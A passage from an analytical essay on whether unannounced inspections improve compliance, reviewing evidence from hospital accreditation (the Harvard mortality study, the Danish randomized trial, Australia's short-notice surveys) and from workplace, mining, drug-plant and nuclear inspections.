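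Some of this prepares staff for the surveyor's questions more than it changes their work, although knowing what to do after a needlestick is useful in itself. Other measures changed daily practice directly. Sebazco's hospital put hand-cleaning products in the hallways as well as in patients' rooms, and she reported a definite improvement in hand hygiene. Neither hospital published a before-and-after comparison. Researchers have since studied whether unannounced surveys improve care, using death rates and a Danish randomized trial.

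The Joint Commission encouraged the habit by requiring a yearly self-assessment from 2006. It also sold a full practice survey that had no direct effect on accreditation, but only one organization had bought one by that spring. Christiansen said that organization's staff were very open with the surveyors because they knew nothing depended on the result. It is hard to get staff to be that open in a real survey, even when the surveyor is friendly.

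Consultants help hospitals stay ready for surveys, and some of them used to work for the Joint Commission. Patton founded a consulting firm after leaving the Joint Commission, and the firm's chief executive in 2023, Jennifer Cowel, was a former surveyor. Joint Commission Resources, an affiliate of the Joint Commission, sells the *2026 Hospital Compliance Assessment Workbook*, which hospitals can use to assess themselves before a survey. The Joint Commission states in its 2026 manual that buyers of such products get no special treatment or confidential information.

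Hospitals also plan for the surveyors' arrival. The Joint Commission advises them to keep a list of leaders to call, and at Kaweah Health the medical staff office notifies doctors by email and phone. These alerts help surveyors meet the people they need to see, but they also give a ward on the fourth floor time to clear its corridor while the surveyors are still in the lobby.

### The argument over the last hour

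CMS told accreditors in 2009 that announcing surveys broke its rules, but early-morning notices continued for 14 more years. In June 2023, *Guidance on Unannounced Surveys, Blackout Dates, and Complaint Investigations* (Wright and Cooper, 2023) ordered all nine accreditors to stop giving hospitals 15 to 60 minutes' warning and to abolish blackout dates. An accreditor that continued either practice could lose its authority to deem hospitals compliant. CMS reviewed this guidance and issued a revised version that September. By November 2025, the Joint Commission had dropped blackout dates and tightened its notification practices, according to *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360* (Morrissey, 2025).

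The 2026 regulation, which takes effect in June 2027, adds the ban to federal rules. It defines an unannounced survey as one that the facility does not expect until surveyors arrive, with no prior notice of any kind. Accreditors must also schedule surveys so that facilities cannot predict them.

Hospitals and others objected when CMS proposed the rule. One commenter asked for 24 hours' notice, arguing that a day was too short for hospitals to change the outcome but would ensure that the right staff were present. CMS answered that a hospital could use the day to bring in extra staff or clean areas it would not otherwise have cleaned, and that absent leaders could use it to appear more involved than they were. Several commenters wanted 30 to 60 minutes' notice so that hospitals could guard against impostors. CMS replied that states inspect without notice and no facility they inspected had reported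 an impostor, and that a hospital may keep surveyors waiting while it checks their identity.

Neither side offered measurements of what a hospital can change in an hour. If hospitals are like the Las Vegas restaurants, an hour's notice would help them clear a blocked fire exit or lock a medicine cart, but would hardly help them make up for a missing training program.

CMS conceded that a 36-month limit makes surveys somewhat predictable, but kept it and told accreditors to vary the week and month of their visits and the timing of any administrative contact beforehand. The rule also bars accreditors from running mock surveys for the facilities they accredit in the 12 months before a re-accreditation survey, or at any time before a first one (CMS, 2026). CMS will watch accreditors' surveyors at work, and accreditors that perform poorly will have to publish a plan of correction.

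In January 2026 the Joint Commission introduced Accreditation 360, a program that removed 714 requirements from its hospital standards, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025). The new manual separates Medicare's requirements from the Joint Commission's own, most of which it merged into 14 "National Performance Goals". The shorter list might give surveyors more time for each item, which the overloaded American nursing-home inspectors never had. The Joint Commission told 24x7 Magazine that the surveys still use tracers and should "feel the exact same".

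The program also lets hospitals meet a Joint Commission specialist between surveys, online or in person, at a time and in a format they choose. The in-person version is a single eight-hour visit per cycle, and hospitals can pick the standards they want to discuss. This puts some of the teaching into a separate, scheduled visit. Hospitals can request it from six to 24 months after their last regular survey (Joint Commission, 2026), so the option ends about eight months before surveyors usually start to return.

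## What hospital studies found about surprise

Supporters of unannounced surveys expect surveyors who arrive without warning to find more faults, and staff who could be inspected on any day to take better care of patients every day. Researchers have counted the faults that surveyors find with and without notice, and they have compared patients treated during a survey with patients treated in other weeks. Nobody has yet measured well whether surprise improves care in weeks without a survey, when hospitals treat nearly all their patients.

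### Deaths in survey weeks

The best-known study covers the Joint Commission's unannounced surveys. A Harvard team led by Michael Barnett, with Anupam Jena as senior author, published it in 2017. The team used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare patients admitted during the week of a survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

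Hospitals did not know which week the surveyors would come, so they could not arrange to have easier patients that week. There were 244,787 admissions in survey weeks and 1,462,339 in the six surrounding weeks, almost exactly six times as many, so hospitals do not seem to have turned people away. The two groups of patients were also similar in age, background and reason for admission.

The 30-day death rate was 7.03 percent for patients admitted in survey weeks and 7.21 percent for the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That is about 290 fewer deaths over the five years, or one for every seven hospitals.

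The interval comes so close to zero that the result could have been luck, so the team ran a permutation test. They gave the hospitals random survey dates 1,000 times and calculated the change in mortality each time. The change around the real dates was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes around the random ones. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the size of the gap remains very uncertain.

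The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. The adjusted difference was 0.38 points (interval 0.03 to 0.74). If these hospitals could keep up the same vigilance all year, there would be 3,600 fewer deaths, according to Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*. That figure assumes that staff can keep up a week's effort for a whole year, and it is uncertain because the interval around the 0.38 is wide. The researchers suggested that teaching hospitals have more staff and money, and have traditionally prepared hard for accreditation.

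It is unclear what staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile* (a gut bacterium that spreads easily in hospitals), in deaths after cardiac arrest, or in two standard measures of patient safety. These are close to what surveyors look at, but some of the safety measures count rare events, which a single week per hospital may be too short to capture. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an account from Harvard Medical School, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car, and Jena calls a survey "an enormous fire drill" that could easily have distracted staff and made care worse. Their explanation is that people under observation pay more attention to everything, which is plausible but rests on having ruled out other explanations.

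The comparison may understate the effect of being watched. Some patients admitted in the days before a survey were still in the hospital when the surveyors arrived, and patients admitted during the survey spent most of their 30 days under ordinary conditions. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because hospitals could still ask for blackout dates in those years, and care may be slightly worse on days when their leaders are away.

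The gain disappeared soon after the surveyors left. By 2008 hospitals had had at least two years to get used to unannounced surveys, which were meant to make them meet the standards all the time. Yet the same staff in the same buildings seem to have done slightly better when surveyors were present, so everyday care was falling short of what those hospitals could manage.

This does not show that unannounced surveys failed, because everyday care might have been worse still if hospitals had known the dates. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group of hospitals with announced surveys, and the Joint Commission no longer had one. In *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a literature review for the Australian government's health-quality commission, Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues (2017) similarly note that the lower mortality could come from the surprise or simply from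 being surveyed.

The main comparison in the Harvard data pools the weeks before a survey with the weeks after it, but separating them could provide evidence about deterrence. Surveyors could come any day in the weeks before, while afterward the hospital knows it is safe from another survey for about 18 months. If the threat of a visit improves care, fewer patients should die in the weeks before than in the weeks after.

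### The Danish trial

The strongest test of whether surprise uncovers more faults comes from Denmark. The national accreditor there surveyed public hospitals every three years, with a shorter visit in between, all on dates the hospitals knew in advance. Doctors complained that preparing for the visits took time away from patients, so the accreditor paid for a randomized trial before deciding whether to stop announcing its surveys.

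*Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), the trial's protocol, explains that the design depended on misleading the hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between the surveyors and its managers, which normally comes straight after a survey. Each therefore assumed that the surveyors would arrive two days before the meeting. They did so at 11 hospitals, but arrived about three months early at the other 12. The researchers kept the allocation in a locked cabinet and told the accreditor as late as they could. They had considered giving two days' notice, but feared that word would get out because Danish hospitals talk to each other.

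All 30 public hospitals in Denmark were invited and 23 took part. Nine surveyors carried out all the inspections in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, and none inspected a hospital in their own region. Each pair spent two days following patients through the wards and scored the hospital on 113 indicators. Nearly all of these measured whether staff were carrying out the hospital's own guidelines. Any score below the highest, "consistent implementation", counted as a fault.

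Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, analyzed 16,202 of these scores, found no significant difference, and concluded that unannounced surveys were no more effective at detecting quality problems. On six critical safety standards, such as identifying patients correctly, unannounced surveys found proportionally more faults on four and fewer on two, but none of these differences was significant.

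The abstract reverses the direction of the overall difference. It gives the difference in non-compliance as −0.6 percentage points, which would mean that surprise surveys found fewer faults. The tables show that surveyors recorded faults in 4.0 percent of scores at the hospitals they surprised and in 3.5 percent at the others. The −0.6 is the difference in compliance, adjusted for differences between indicators. Surprise surveys therefore found slightly more faults, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

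#### Why the groups may have behaved alike

A null result in this trial could mean that Danish hospitals do not try to look better for surveyors, or that the trial gave them no reason to. The researchers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. The penalty F in the deterrence model was therefore close to zero, which would give hospitals little reason to prepare for an announced visit.

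Before the results came in, Simonsen and colleagues warned that hospitals in the announced group might not prepare, either because they doubted the date or because they wanted to test their staff in an unrehearsed survey at little political risk. That would make the announced and unannounced groups look alike. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumors that hospitals had agreed not to prepare, but could not confirm them in any of the five regions. Even an ordinary Danish survey had no formal financial consequences, although the accreditor published the results online.

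The surprise was also incomplete. The 12 hospitals in the unannounced group knew a survey was coming and believed it was three months away. The Abu Dhabi hospital's scores had been climbing for most of a year before its survey. If some Danish hospitals also began preparing early, surveyors who arrived three months before the expected date would have found them partly ready.

#### How much information 16,202 scores contain

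Scores from the same hospital resemble each other. If a hospital trains its nurses well, the benefit shows up on every ward and in many indicators, so the seven-hundredth score from that hospital adds much less than the first. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between hospitals. The number of scores then has to be divided by

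design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of scores per hospital, here about 704.

Simonsen and colleagues planned the trial assuming that ρ would be 0.01. This gives a design effect of about 8, so 16,202 scores contain as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. They expected faults in 5 percent of scores at hospitals with announced inspections and 10 percent at those with unannounced inspections, and calculated a 98 percent chance of detecting a difference that large.

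Ehlers and colleagues reported that ρ, the correlation between scores from the same hospital, was in fact 0.11. The design effect is therefore about 78, so the 16,202 scores are equivalent to about 207 independent ones, or nine per hospital. Recording more indicators would hardly have helped, because at this correlation a hospital can supply at most about nine independent scores (1 divided by 0.11). Under the trial's own assumptions about fault rates, the chance of detecting the five-point gap drops from 98 percent to just over 25 percent.

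The published confidence interval is nevertheless narrow, running from 1.3 points fewer faults under surprise to 2.5 points more, which excludes the five-point gap. But it is inconsistent with a correlation of 0.11. The interval uses a standard error of 0.98 points, whereas a correlation that high implies about 2.6. With that larger standard error, the interval would run from 4.6 points fewer faults to 5.8 points more, which just includes a five-point gap.

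Working backwards from the published standard error gives a correlation of about 0.014, close to the one in the plan. Ehlers and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. They may have calculated the correlation on a different scale, or their standard error may be too small. They estimated it by repeating the analysis on 100 random samples of the 23 hospitals. The analysis failed on 22 of the samples, and leaving those out may have made the results look more stable than they were.

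The narrower interval is probably closer to the truth. A correlation of 0.11 would mean that fault rates typically differed between hospitals by six or seven points around an average of 4 percent, which could happen only if a few hospitals were far worse than the rest. But even the narrower interval allows for an increase of 2.5 points from a starting rate of 3.5 percent of scores, or about 70 percent more faults, which would matter to an inspectorate. The trial makes it unlikely that surprise doubles the number of faults found when the result has no consequences. It provides little evidence about smaller effects, or about hospitals that could lose their funding.

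Denmark kept its announced surveys, although the unannounced ones caused few practical problems. Surveyors had no trouble finding the staff or records they needed, and managers and staff reacted well to the surprise.

### Two days' notice, and visits to the same place twice

In an earlier Australian study, *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012), twenty healthcare organizations and seven general practices volunteered for an extra survey with two days' notice. The researchers compared each organization's ratings with those from its own latest announced survey. The normal notice was four months for the healthcare organizations and a year for the general practices.

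Overall ratings were similar, but more organizations would have fallen below the accreditation threshold in the short-notice survey. Both groups also did worse on clinical standards than they had with full notice. The difference was smaller for administrative standards. This fits the idea that notice mostly helps with things staff do on the day, such as careful handovers between shifts, which can lapse more easily than a written policy.

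The design leaves other explanations open. The short-notice survey always came second, so a drop in scores might reflect the slackening that follows any survey. Organizations that volunteer may also have done unusually well on their previous survey, in which case their next score would tend to be lower however much notice they got. The surveyors had special training and checked only about a third of the usual items, chosen because they were national safety priorities. Hinchcliff, who had worked on the test, and colleagues called its design "questionable" and its sample too small for reliable conclusions.

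Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, tried the opposite order in Dutch nursing homes, with the unannounced visit first and the announced one later. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones. They did give inspectors a better view of the care residents received, while announced visits were better for judging how a home was organized. A home could fix the problems found at the surprise visit before the inspectors returned, which should have left fewer risks to find at the announced visit. Since the surprise visits still did not reveal more risks, the order is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The study was small and exploratory, however.

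Inspectors can see care more clearly on an unannounced visit without finding more risks, because many of the risks they list, such as missing protocols or too few qualified nurses, do not change from day to day and can be found on any visit. Coming unannounced gives them a sense of how residents are treated by staff who have not had time to prepare, which a list of risks may not record.

Averages can also hide a difference between good and bad organizations. Hinchcliff and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Fiene, in which inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of American childcare centers that had had an announced inspection in the previous six months. Centers that had done well before did about as well, while those that had done badly did even worse. If hospitals are similar, surprise would add little in a system like Denmark's, where more than 96 percent of scores were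 perfect even without notice. An inspectorate would gain most by using surprise on organizations it already doubts, but it would be relying on the announced visit to identify them.

Unannounced surveyors also stop being a surprise once they introduce themselves. If staff become more careful within an hour or two, as the Harvard results suggest, then surveyors see slightly better care than usual whether or not the visit was announced. This would narrow the gap between announced and unannounced surveys in all of these studies.

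### Australia's switch to short notice

In 2017, Hinchcliff and colleagues concluded that too little research existed to say whether announced or short-notice surveys were better. They thought announced surveys remained indispensable, because some standards need evidence that takes time to assemble, and suggested using short-notice visits as a supplement, for instance to follow up poor results. In July 2023, Australia went further than the evidence had and replaced announced surveys entirely with short-notice ones for hospitals and day surgeries that already had accreditation.

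The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice accreditation assessment* (2024) sets the notice period for most hospitals at 24 hours, which in practice means one full business day. Remote hospitals without good public transport get 48 hours. Places that outsiders need permission to enter, such as prisons and some Aboriginal communities, get two to four weeks. A hospital that fails a standard has 60 business days to fix the problem before the accreditor makes its final decision, so the penalty is mild for hospitals that can fix it.

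Australia's window is much wider than the American one. The survey can take place at almost any time in a three-year cycle, but must start at least four months before the cycle ends. A hospital surveyed late in one cycle could be surveyed again just over six months later, early in the next. One surveyed in the first few months knows that another survey is unlikely before the cycle ends, and may go almost four years without a visit. Hospitals can exclude up to 20 business days per cycle, but must justify each request. Those days are under 3 percent of the working days in three years, so excluding them reveals little about the survey date.

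One piece of evidence behind the change came from two Queensland hospitals, Logan, with 435 beds, and Beaudesert, with 22. They had four accreditation surveys at 48 hours' notice between late 2017 and late 2018. *Short-notice (48 hours) ACCREDITATION trial in Australia*, by Uren, Vidakovic and colleagues, reports the results of staff questionnaires. Before the trial, staff said they spent an average of 21 percent of their working week preparing for accreditation. In the two later questionnaires, the averages were 10 and 6 percent. Staff also said they were at least as engaged in quality and safety work as before.

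These are opinions from people with an interest in the outcome. The questionnaire went to 115 staff responsible for accreditation paperwork, and between 31 and 52 replied each time. Most of the authors worked at the two hospitals. There was no comparison hospital. Uren and colleagues acknowledge that the hospitals had spent three years preparing before they asked to join the trial, and the reported savings don't include that effort.

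The staff's answers are also weak evidence of whether short notice revealed more faults. The clearest improvement was in how many agreed that the survey had identified the hospitals' "strengths and achievements". About half of respondents to the final questionnaire saw no difference in how accurately the results reflected day-to-day care, and about a third thought accuracy had improved. The two hospitals met every standard on all four visits. That may show that good care had become routine there, as Uren and colleagues believe, but surveys that find no faults are poor evidence that short notice is better at finding them.

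### Whether everyday care improves

None of the studies so far compares ordinary weeks at hospitals that get notice with ordinary weeks at hospitals that do not. The Joint Commission's switch to unannounced inspections in 2006 might have allowed a similar comparison, since researchers could look for a change in the trend. But Ehlers and colleagues summarized the studies of that switch and wrote that they gave no clear picture. Every hospital the Joint Commission accredited changed at about the same time, so other changes at American hospitals in those years could also have affected the trend.

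Evidence on whether accreditation improves care, with or without notice, is patchy. Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies and found only one randomized trial. Accreditation tended to go with shorter stays and better scores for following recommended procedures. The findings on mortality conflicted, and patients were no more satisfied. Several studies reported that accreditation made staff more stressed, and one found that nurses were more anxious and depressed while preparing for it. If short notice does reduce the time spent preparing, it could benefit staff even if patients' care stays the same, but it could also spread the anxiety over three years.

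Scanlan, Flenady and Judd (2024), in *Impact of short‐notice accreditation assessments on hospitals' patient safety and quality culture*, searched 3,317 records and found only five relevant studies. None had measured how short notice affects a hospital's safety culture, the habits and attitudes that shape how staff handle risk.

All three of those researchers are now part of a team studying the new Australian system at a 331-bed hospital and a 36-bed hospital in Queensland. According to the protocol that Scanlan and colleagues published in April 2026, the team will compare 12 months of routine data from before the first short-notice survey with six months from after it. The data include death rates, hospital-acquired infections and unplanned returns to surgery. Staff will also fill in a questionnaire on safety culture before and after the survey, and give interviews. The team was still collecting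 data when the protocol appeared.

Routine data are a good choice, because hospitals collect them whether or not surveyors are present. But the protocol includes no hospitals that still get full notice, and the mandate had left almost none in Australia to compare with. Short notice became compulsory in July 2023, and these hospitals had not yet had their first such survey when the team wrote the protocol. For most or all of the 12 months before that survey, they probably already knew that surveyors could arrive at a day's notice. If that threat improves everyday care, the baseline will already include the improvement. The study can still detect a change after the survey itself, which is close to what Devkaran and O'Farrell measured in Abu Dhabi when hospitals knew the date.

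A regulator could avoid this by moving a random half of hospitals to short notice a year or two before the rest. Researchers could then compare death and infection rates in ordinary weeks between the two groups while the surveys counted for both. This comparison wasn't possible in Australia, which moved all its hospitals at once.

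## Surprise inspections of workplaces, mines, drug plants and nuclear sites

Insurance claims record many workplace injuries throughout the year, so researchers can measure safety in weeks when no inspector is present, which the hospital studies mostly could not do. For a decade, California's inspectors chose some of their sites at random, which let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected. Mines, foreign drug factories and uranium plants offer no comparison as clean, but they show what an inspectorate needs before a surprise visit can work: a right to enter, a fast route from the gate to whatever it wants to see, plans that do not leak, and a penalty that the owner fears.

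### A ban on tipping off

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces in more than half of the American states and oversees state agencies that do so in the rest. A federal regulation, *Advance notice of inspections*, lets OSHA warn an employer only when workers are in imminent danger, when a visit needs special preparation or has to happen after hours, when people needed for the inspection might otherwise be absent, or when OSHA's local director thinks that notice would make the inspection more thorough. Employers normally get no more than 24 hours' notice, and they must tell the workers' representative so that workers can prepare too. Anyone, including OSHA staff, who warns an employer without permission risks a $1,000 fine and six months in jail.

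The third exception covers the worry hospitals raised with CMS about absent leaders, but OSHA handles it case by case instead of giving everyone a day's warning. The California Code (2019) has a similar ban, but it is stricter about visits that follow a worker's complaint, allowing notice only if someone is in imminent danger.

A ban on advance notice does little if the employer can refuse entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could turn away an OSHA inspector who had no warrant. An inspector who returns with a warrant two days later has in effect given two days' notice. The Court foresaw this, as OSHA (1980) pointed out, and accepted that the agency might need to get warrants in advance from a judge who had not heard the employer's side. Six months later, a federal district court ruled that OSHA's regulation did not give it the power to ask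 for such warrants. In 1980, the agency rewrote the regulation to claim that power explicitly.

### Injuries after a random visit

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied inspections that Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, made at randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. They matched each of 409 inspected firms with an eligible firm that had not been chosen, in the same industry and region and as close as possible in size. All were single-site firms with at least 10 employees.

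The researchers measured injuries by claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file or hide a claim. They did not use the injury logs that OSHA makes employers keep, since inspectors often find these incomplete and order employers to improve them, which can make injuries seem to rise. When OSHA fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

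Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than matched firms and 26 percent lower injury costs. The reduction seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the team studied. About 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, against 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment, payroll and sales grew at about the same rate in both groups. But the confidence interval for sales runs from 8.4 percent lower to 8.8 percent higher, so the study could have missed a fair amount of harm to some firms' business.

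Levine also estimated that each inspection was worth $98,000 to $197,000 to employers and their insurers over five years. At least two-thirds of that value comes from an insurer's survey in which executives estimated the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production. The direct saving in insurance costs was about $33,000.

The five-year effect contrasts with the American hospitals, where the drop in deaths disappeared soon after the surveyors left. Fear of another visit probably doesn't explain why the effect lasted. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so under the p × F > c rule an employer who saved $5,000 a year by ignoring a standard would have to expect a penalty of more than $500,000. The risk is higher in dangerous industries, and repeat offenders face larger fines, but it is still hard to make the expected penalty exceed the savings.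 It seems more likely that inspectors got employers to make lasting fixes, such as bolting guards to machines. Levine mentions that possibility, along with advice from the inspector and greater awareness of hazards after a visit.

The study is less informative about surprise itself, because California bans advance notice of inspections and there was no announced group to compare. The firms that were not inspected had faced the same threat of a visit, so the study measured the added effect of being inspected. Levine acknowledged that the method could not detect the threat's effect at workplaces that inspectors never reach.

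### Choosing the sites

Random selection was useful for research, but it is not the best way to choose sites when an agency can make only a few inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal OSHA program that had also allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 percent. They then trained machine-learning models on the data to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with the same number of inspections.

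OSHA tends to inspect workplaces with high past injury rates. But a workplace that has had an unusually bad year usually has a better one next, whether or not it is inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) add in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that the most dangerous workplaces may not be the ones that respond most to an inspection. Still, inspecting the sites with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as inspecting the most responsive ones. These are estimates from past data, and employers might behave differently once they learned how OSHA was choosing sites.

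Extra inspections can achieve little when they are not targeted, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was 960 heavily polluting plants, according to a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the fieldwork. The regulator inspected 479 of them as usual. The other 481 were guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections.

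The plants with extra visits complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator was already choosing which plants to inspect. It visited about half of the plants less than once a year, but visited those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The extra visits went to plants chosen by lottery, so they found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did.

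Extreme violators matter so much because the regulator could shut a plant or cut off its electricity but had neither the staff nor the money to pursue every breach. Suppose it acts only against extreme cases, and 10 plants in 100 are extreme. A random visit then has a 1-in-10 chance of leading to a penalty, and the owner of an ordinary dirty plant has little to fear from three inspections a year. If the regulator's hunches about where to go are right three times in ten, each visit it chooses is three times as likely to lead to a penalty as a random one. In the researchers' simulations, the visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That result depends on their model of how the regulator behaves, but the finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators comes directly from the experiment. The researchers also found that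 the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have improved its choices.

California's random inspections had a much larger effect, even though both programs drew from a list of risky sites. This may be because an owner pays only once to repair a machine, but has to keep paying to run the equipment that cleans a factory's waste, and can save money by switching it off when the inspector leaves.

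Targeting makes inspections somewhat less surprising. If half of the plants get less than one visit a year, their owners can probably tell that an inspection is unlikely. An inspectorate can limit this by assigning a share of its visits by lottery. Those visits would also provide data for checking whether the targeting works, as random visits did for Johnson and colleagues.

### The minutes before the coal face

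On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. It was the deadliest American coal mine disaster in 40 years, and the mine's managers had a system for defeating surprise inspections. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) already inspected without notice, and the law barred mine staff from warning of an inspection. But an inspector who enters through the gate still has to get underground. The trip can give miners from 10 minutes to more than an hour to prepare, the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, reported.

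Massey's staff used that time to warn crews underground. Security guards sent out radio alerts when inspectors entered the property, according to evidence summarized in ISHN's *Mining exec charged for giving heads up on MSHA inspections*. Dispatchers passed the warning to the crews. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, MSHA's official report by Page, Watkins and colleagues, cites dispatchers' testimony that there would be consequences if they did not make the call. Crews fixed or hid hazards before the inspectors reached them, and managers changed the airflow in the parts of the mine that inspectors planned to visit. MSHA (2012) confirmed in an internal review of its enforcement that foremen were able to correct violations before anyone arrived to record them.

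A warning is worth most to an operator whose violations take less time to hide than the inspector takes to arrive. Air can be redirected in minutes. Coal dust is different, and dust was the fuel that turned a small methane explosion into one that killed miners nearly a mile away. It had built up over days, weeks and months, and the company had put down far too little of the crushed rock that stops it from burning. Nobody could have cleaned that up in an hour. Page and colleagues also found hazards that the company had recorded in the official safety book, which inspectors were entitled to read, and then left uncorrected. Advance warning therefore can't be the whole reason that inspectors did not prevent the disaster. (MSHA wrote both reports, and had an interest in stressing what the company had hidden.)

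The warnings were part of a wider effort to control what inspectors learned. The company recorded some hazards only in a second set of books, which it kept for production and maintenance and did not show to inspectors. It reported half of the accidents that MSHA later counted for 2009. Miners told investigators that they feared for their jobs if they complained, and MSHA's anonymous hotline received no complaint about conditions underground at the mine in about four years. An inspector who arrives unannounced but relies on records and conversations can still learn only what the company allows.

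After the explosion, MSHA began trying to stop staff from warning miners underground that inspectors had arrived. International Coal News reported that inspectors took over the phone lines at four underground mines in Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia before staff could raise the alarm. In a round of intensive inspections at 57 mines that April, they caught miners giving illegal warnings in at least two cases. There may have been more, since a successful warning leaves inspectors little to notice. Two years later, ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on* reported new cases.

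Prosecutors secured five convictions. The mine's security chief, Hughie Stover, had told guards to give the warnings and then denied to federal agents that the practice existed. He also had thousands of pages of security records thrown away. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison for lying and obstructing the investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (2012). That is six times the maximum prison term that OSHA's rules set for giving an illegal warning. The mine's superintendent pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included the warnings.

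Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, got a year in prison and a $250,000 fine in 2016 for conspiring to break safety standards. Witnesses at the trial described organized efforts to obstruct inspectors, and a former manager testified to having warned Blankenship before the explosion that ignoring or defrauding MSHA could lead to deaths, according to the Justice Department's *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison*. All of these penalties came after 29 people had died. They may deter other executives, but a manager deciding whether to tip off workers about an inspection has to consider the chance of being caught that day, which was small.

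### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out about 12,000 domestic inspections a year, most of them without notice, and 3,000 in more than 90 other countries. Foreign manufacturers have often had weeks to prepare. *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that the FDA found signs during some announced foreign inspections that staff had used the time to remove paper records and delete files.

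Distance explains much of the difference. An American inspector needs a visa, a flight and often an interpreter, and arranging any of these can alert the company. Some inspectors also let the companies they were visiting arrange their hotels and cars, which revealed when they would arrive.

The FDA began a pilot program of unannounced foreign inspections in India and China in 2014 and paused it in 2015, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The two countries have more than a third of the foreign plants that supply the American market. Congress ordered a new pilot in its 2022 budget, according to RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*. Cooley dates the restart to 2021, when that budget year began, while NSF's *US FDA* (2025) dates it to March 2022 in India and July 2023 in China.

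By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. The agency can therefore inspect Indian factories without notice, but these counts are not evidence of whether surprise inspections find more problems. Comparing the pilot's announced and unannounced inspections would be a fair test only if the FDA had not reserved surprise for plants it already suspected.

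On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced that it would extend unannounced inspections to foreign plants generally, including those that make food. It planned to stop its inspectors from accepting travel arrangements from industry, and reminded companies that it can take action against any firm that delays an inspection or refuses entry. The agency supported the change by noting that it finds serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, despite giving foreign plants advance notice. That is a reason to inspect foreign plants more often, but it is weak evidence that notice helps plants hide faults, because the FDA may choose riskier plants when it has to pay for travel abroad.

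An official in the FDA's drug inspectorate later said that the agency was "ramping up" unannounced foreign inspections, according to RAPS. She also said that the inspectorate could no longer routinely visit each plant every two years because it was concentrating on the riskiest ones, which had made the timing less predictable. Rarer visits may not deter anyone even if they are harder to predict, because spreading fewer visits over the same period lowers p in the deterrence model. The FDA counted more than 17,000 inspections at home and abroad in its 2025 financial year, and named travel as one of the limits on how many it can do. FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* says that the results of the buildup may take years to compile and understand.

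### Inside the enrichment hall

Operators of nuclear sites have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to weapons. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at most plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agency may also carry out a random sample of these inspections with no notice.

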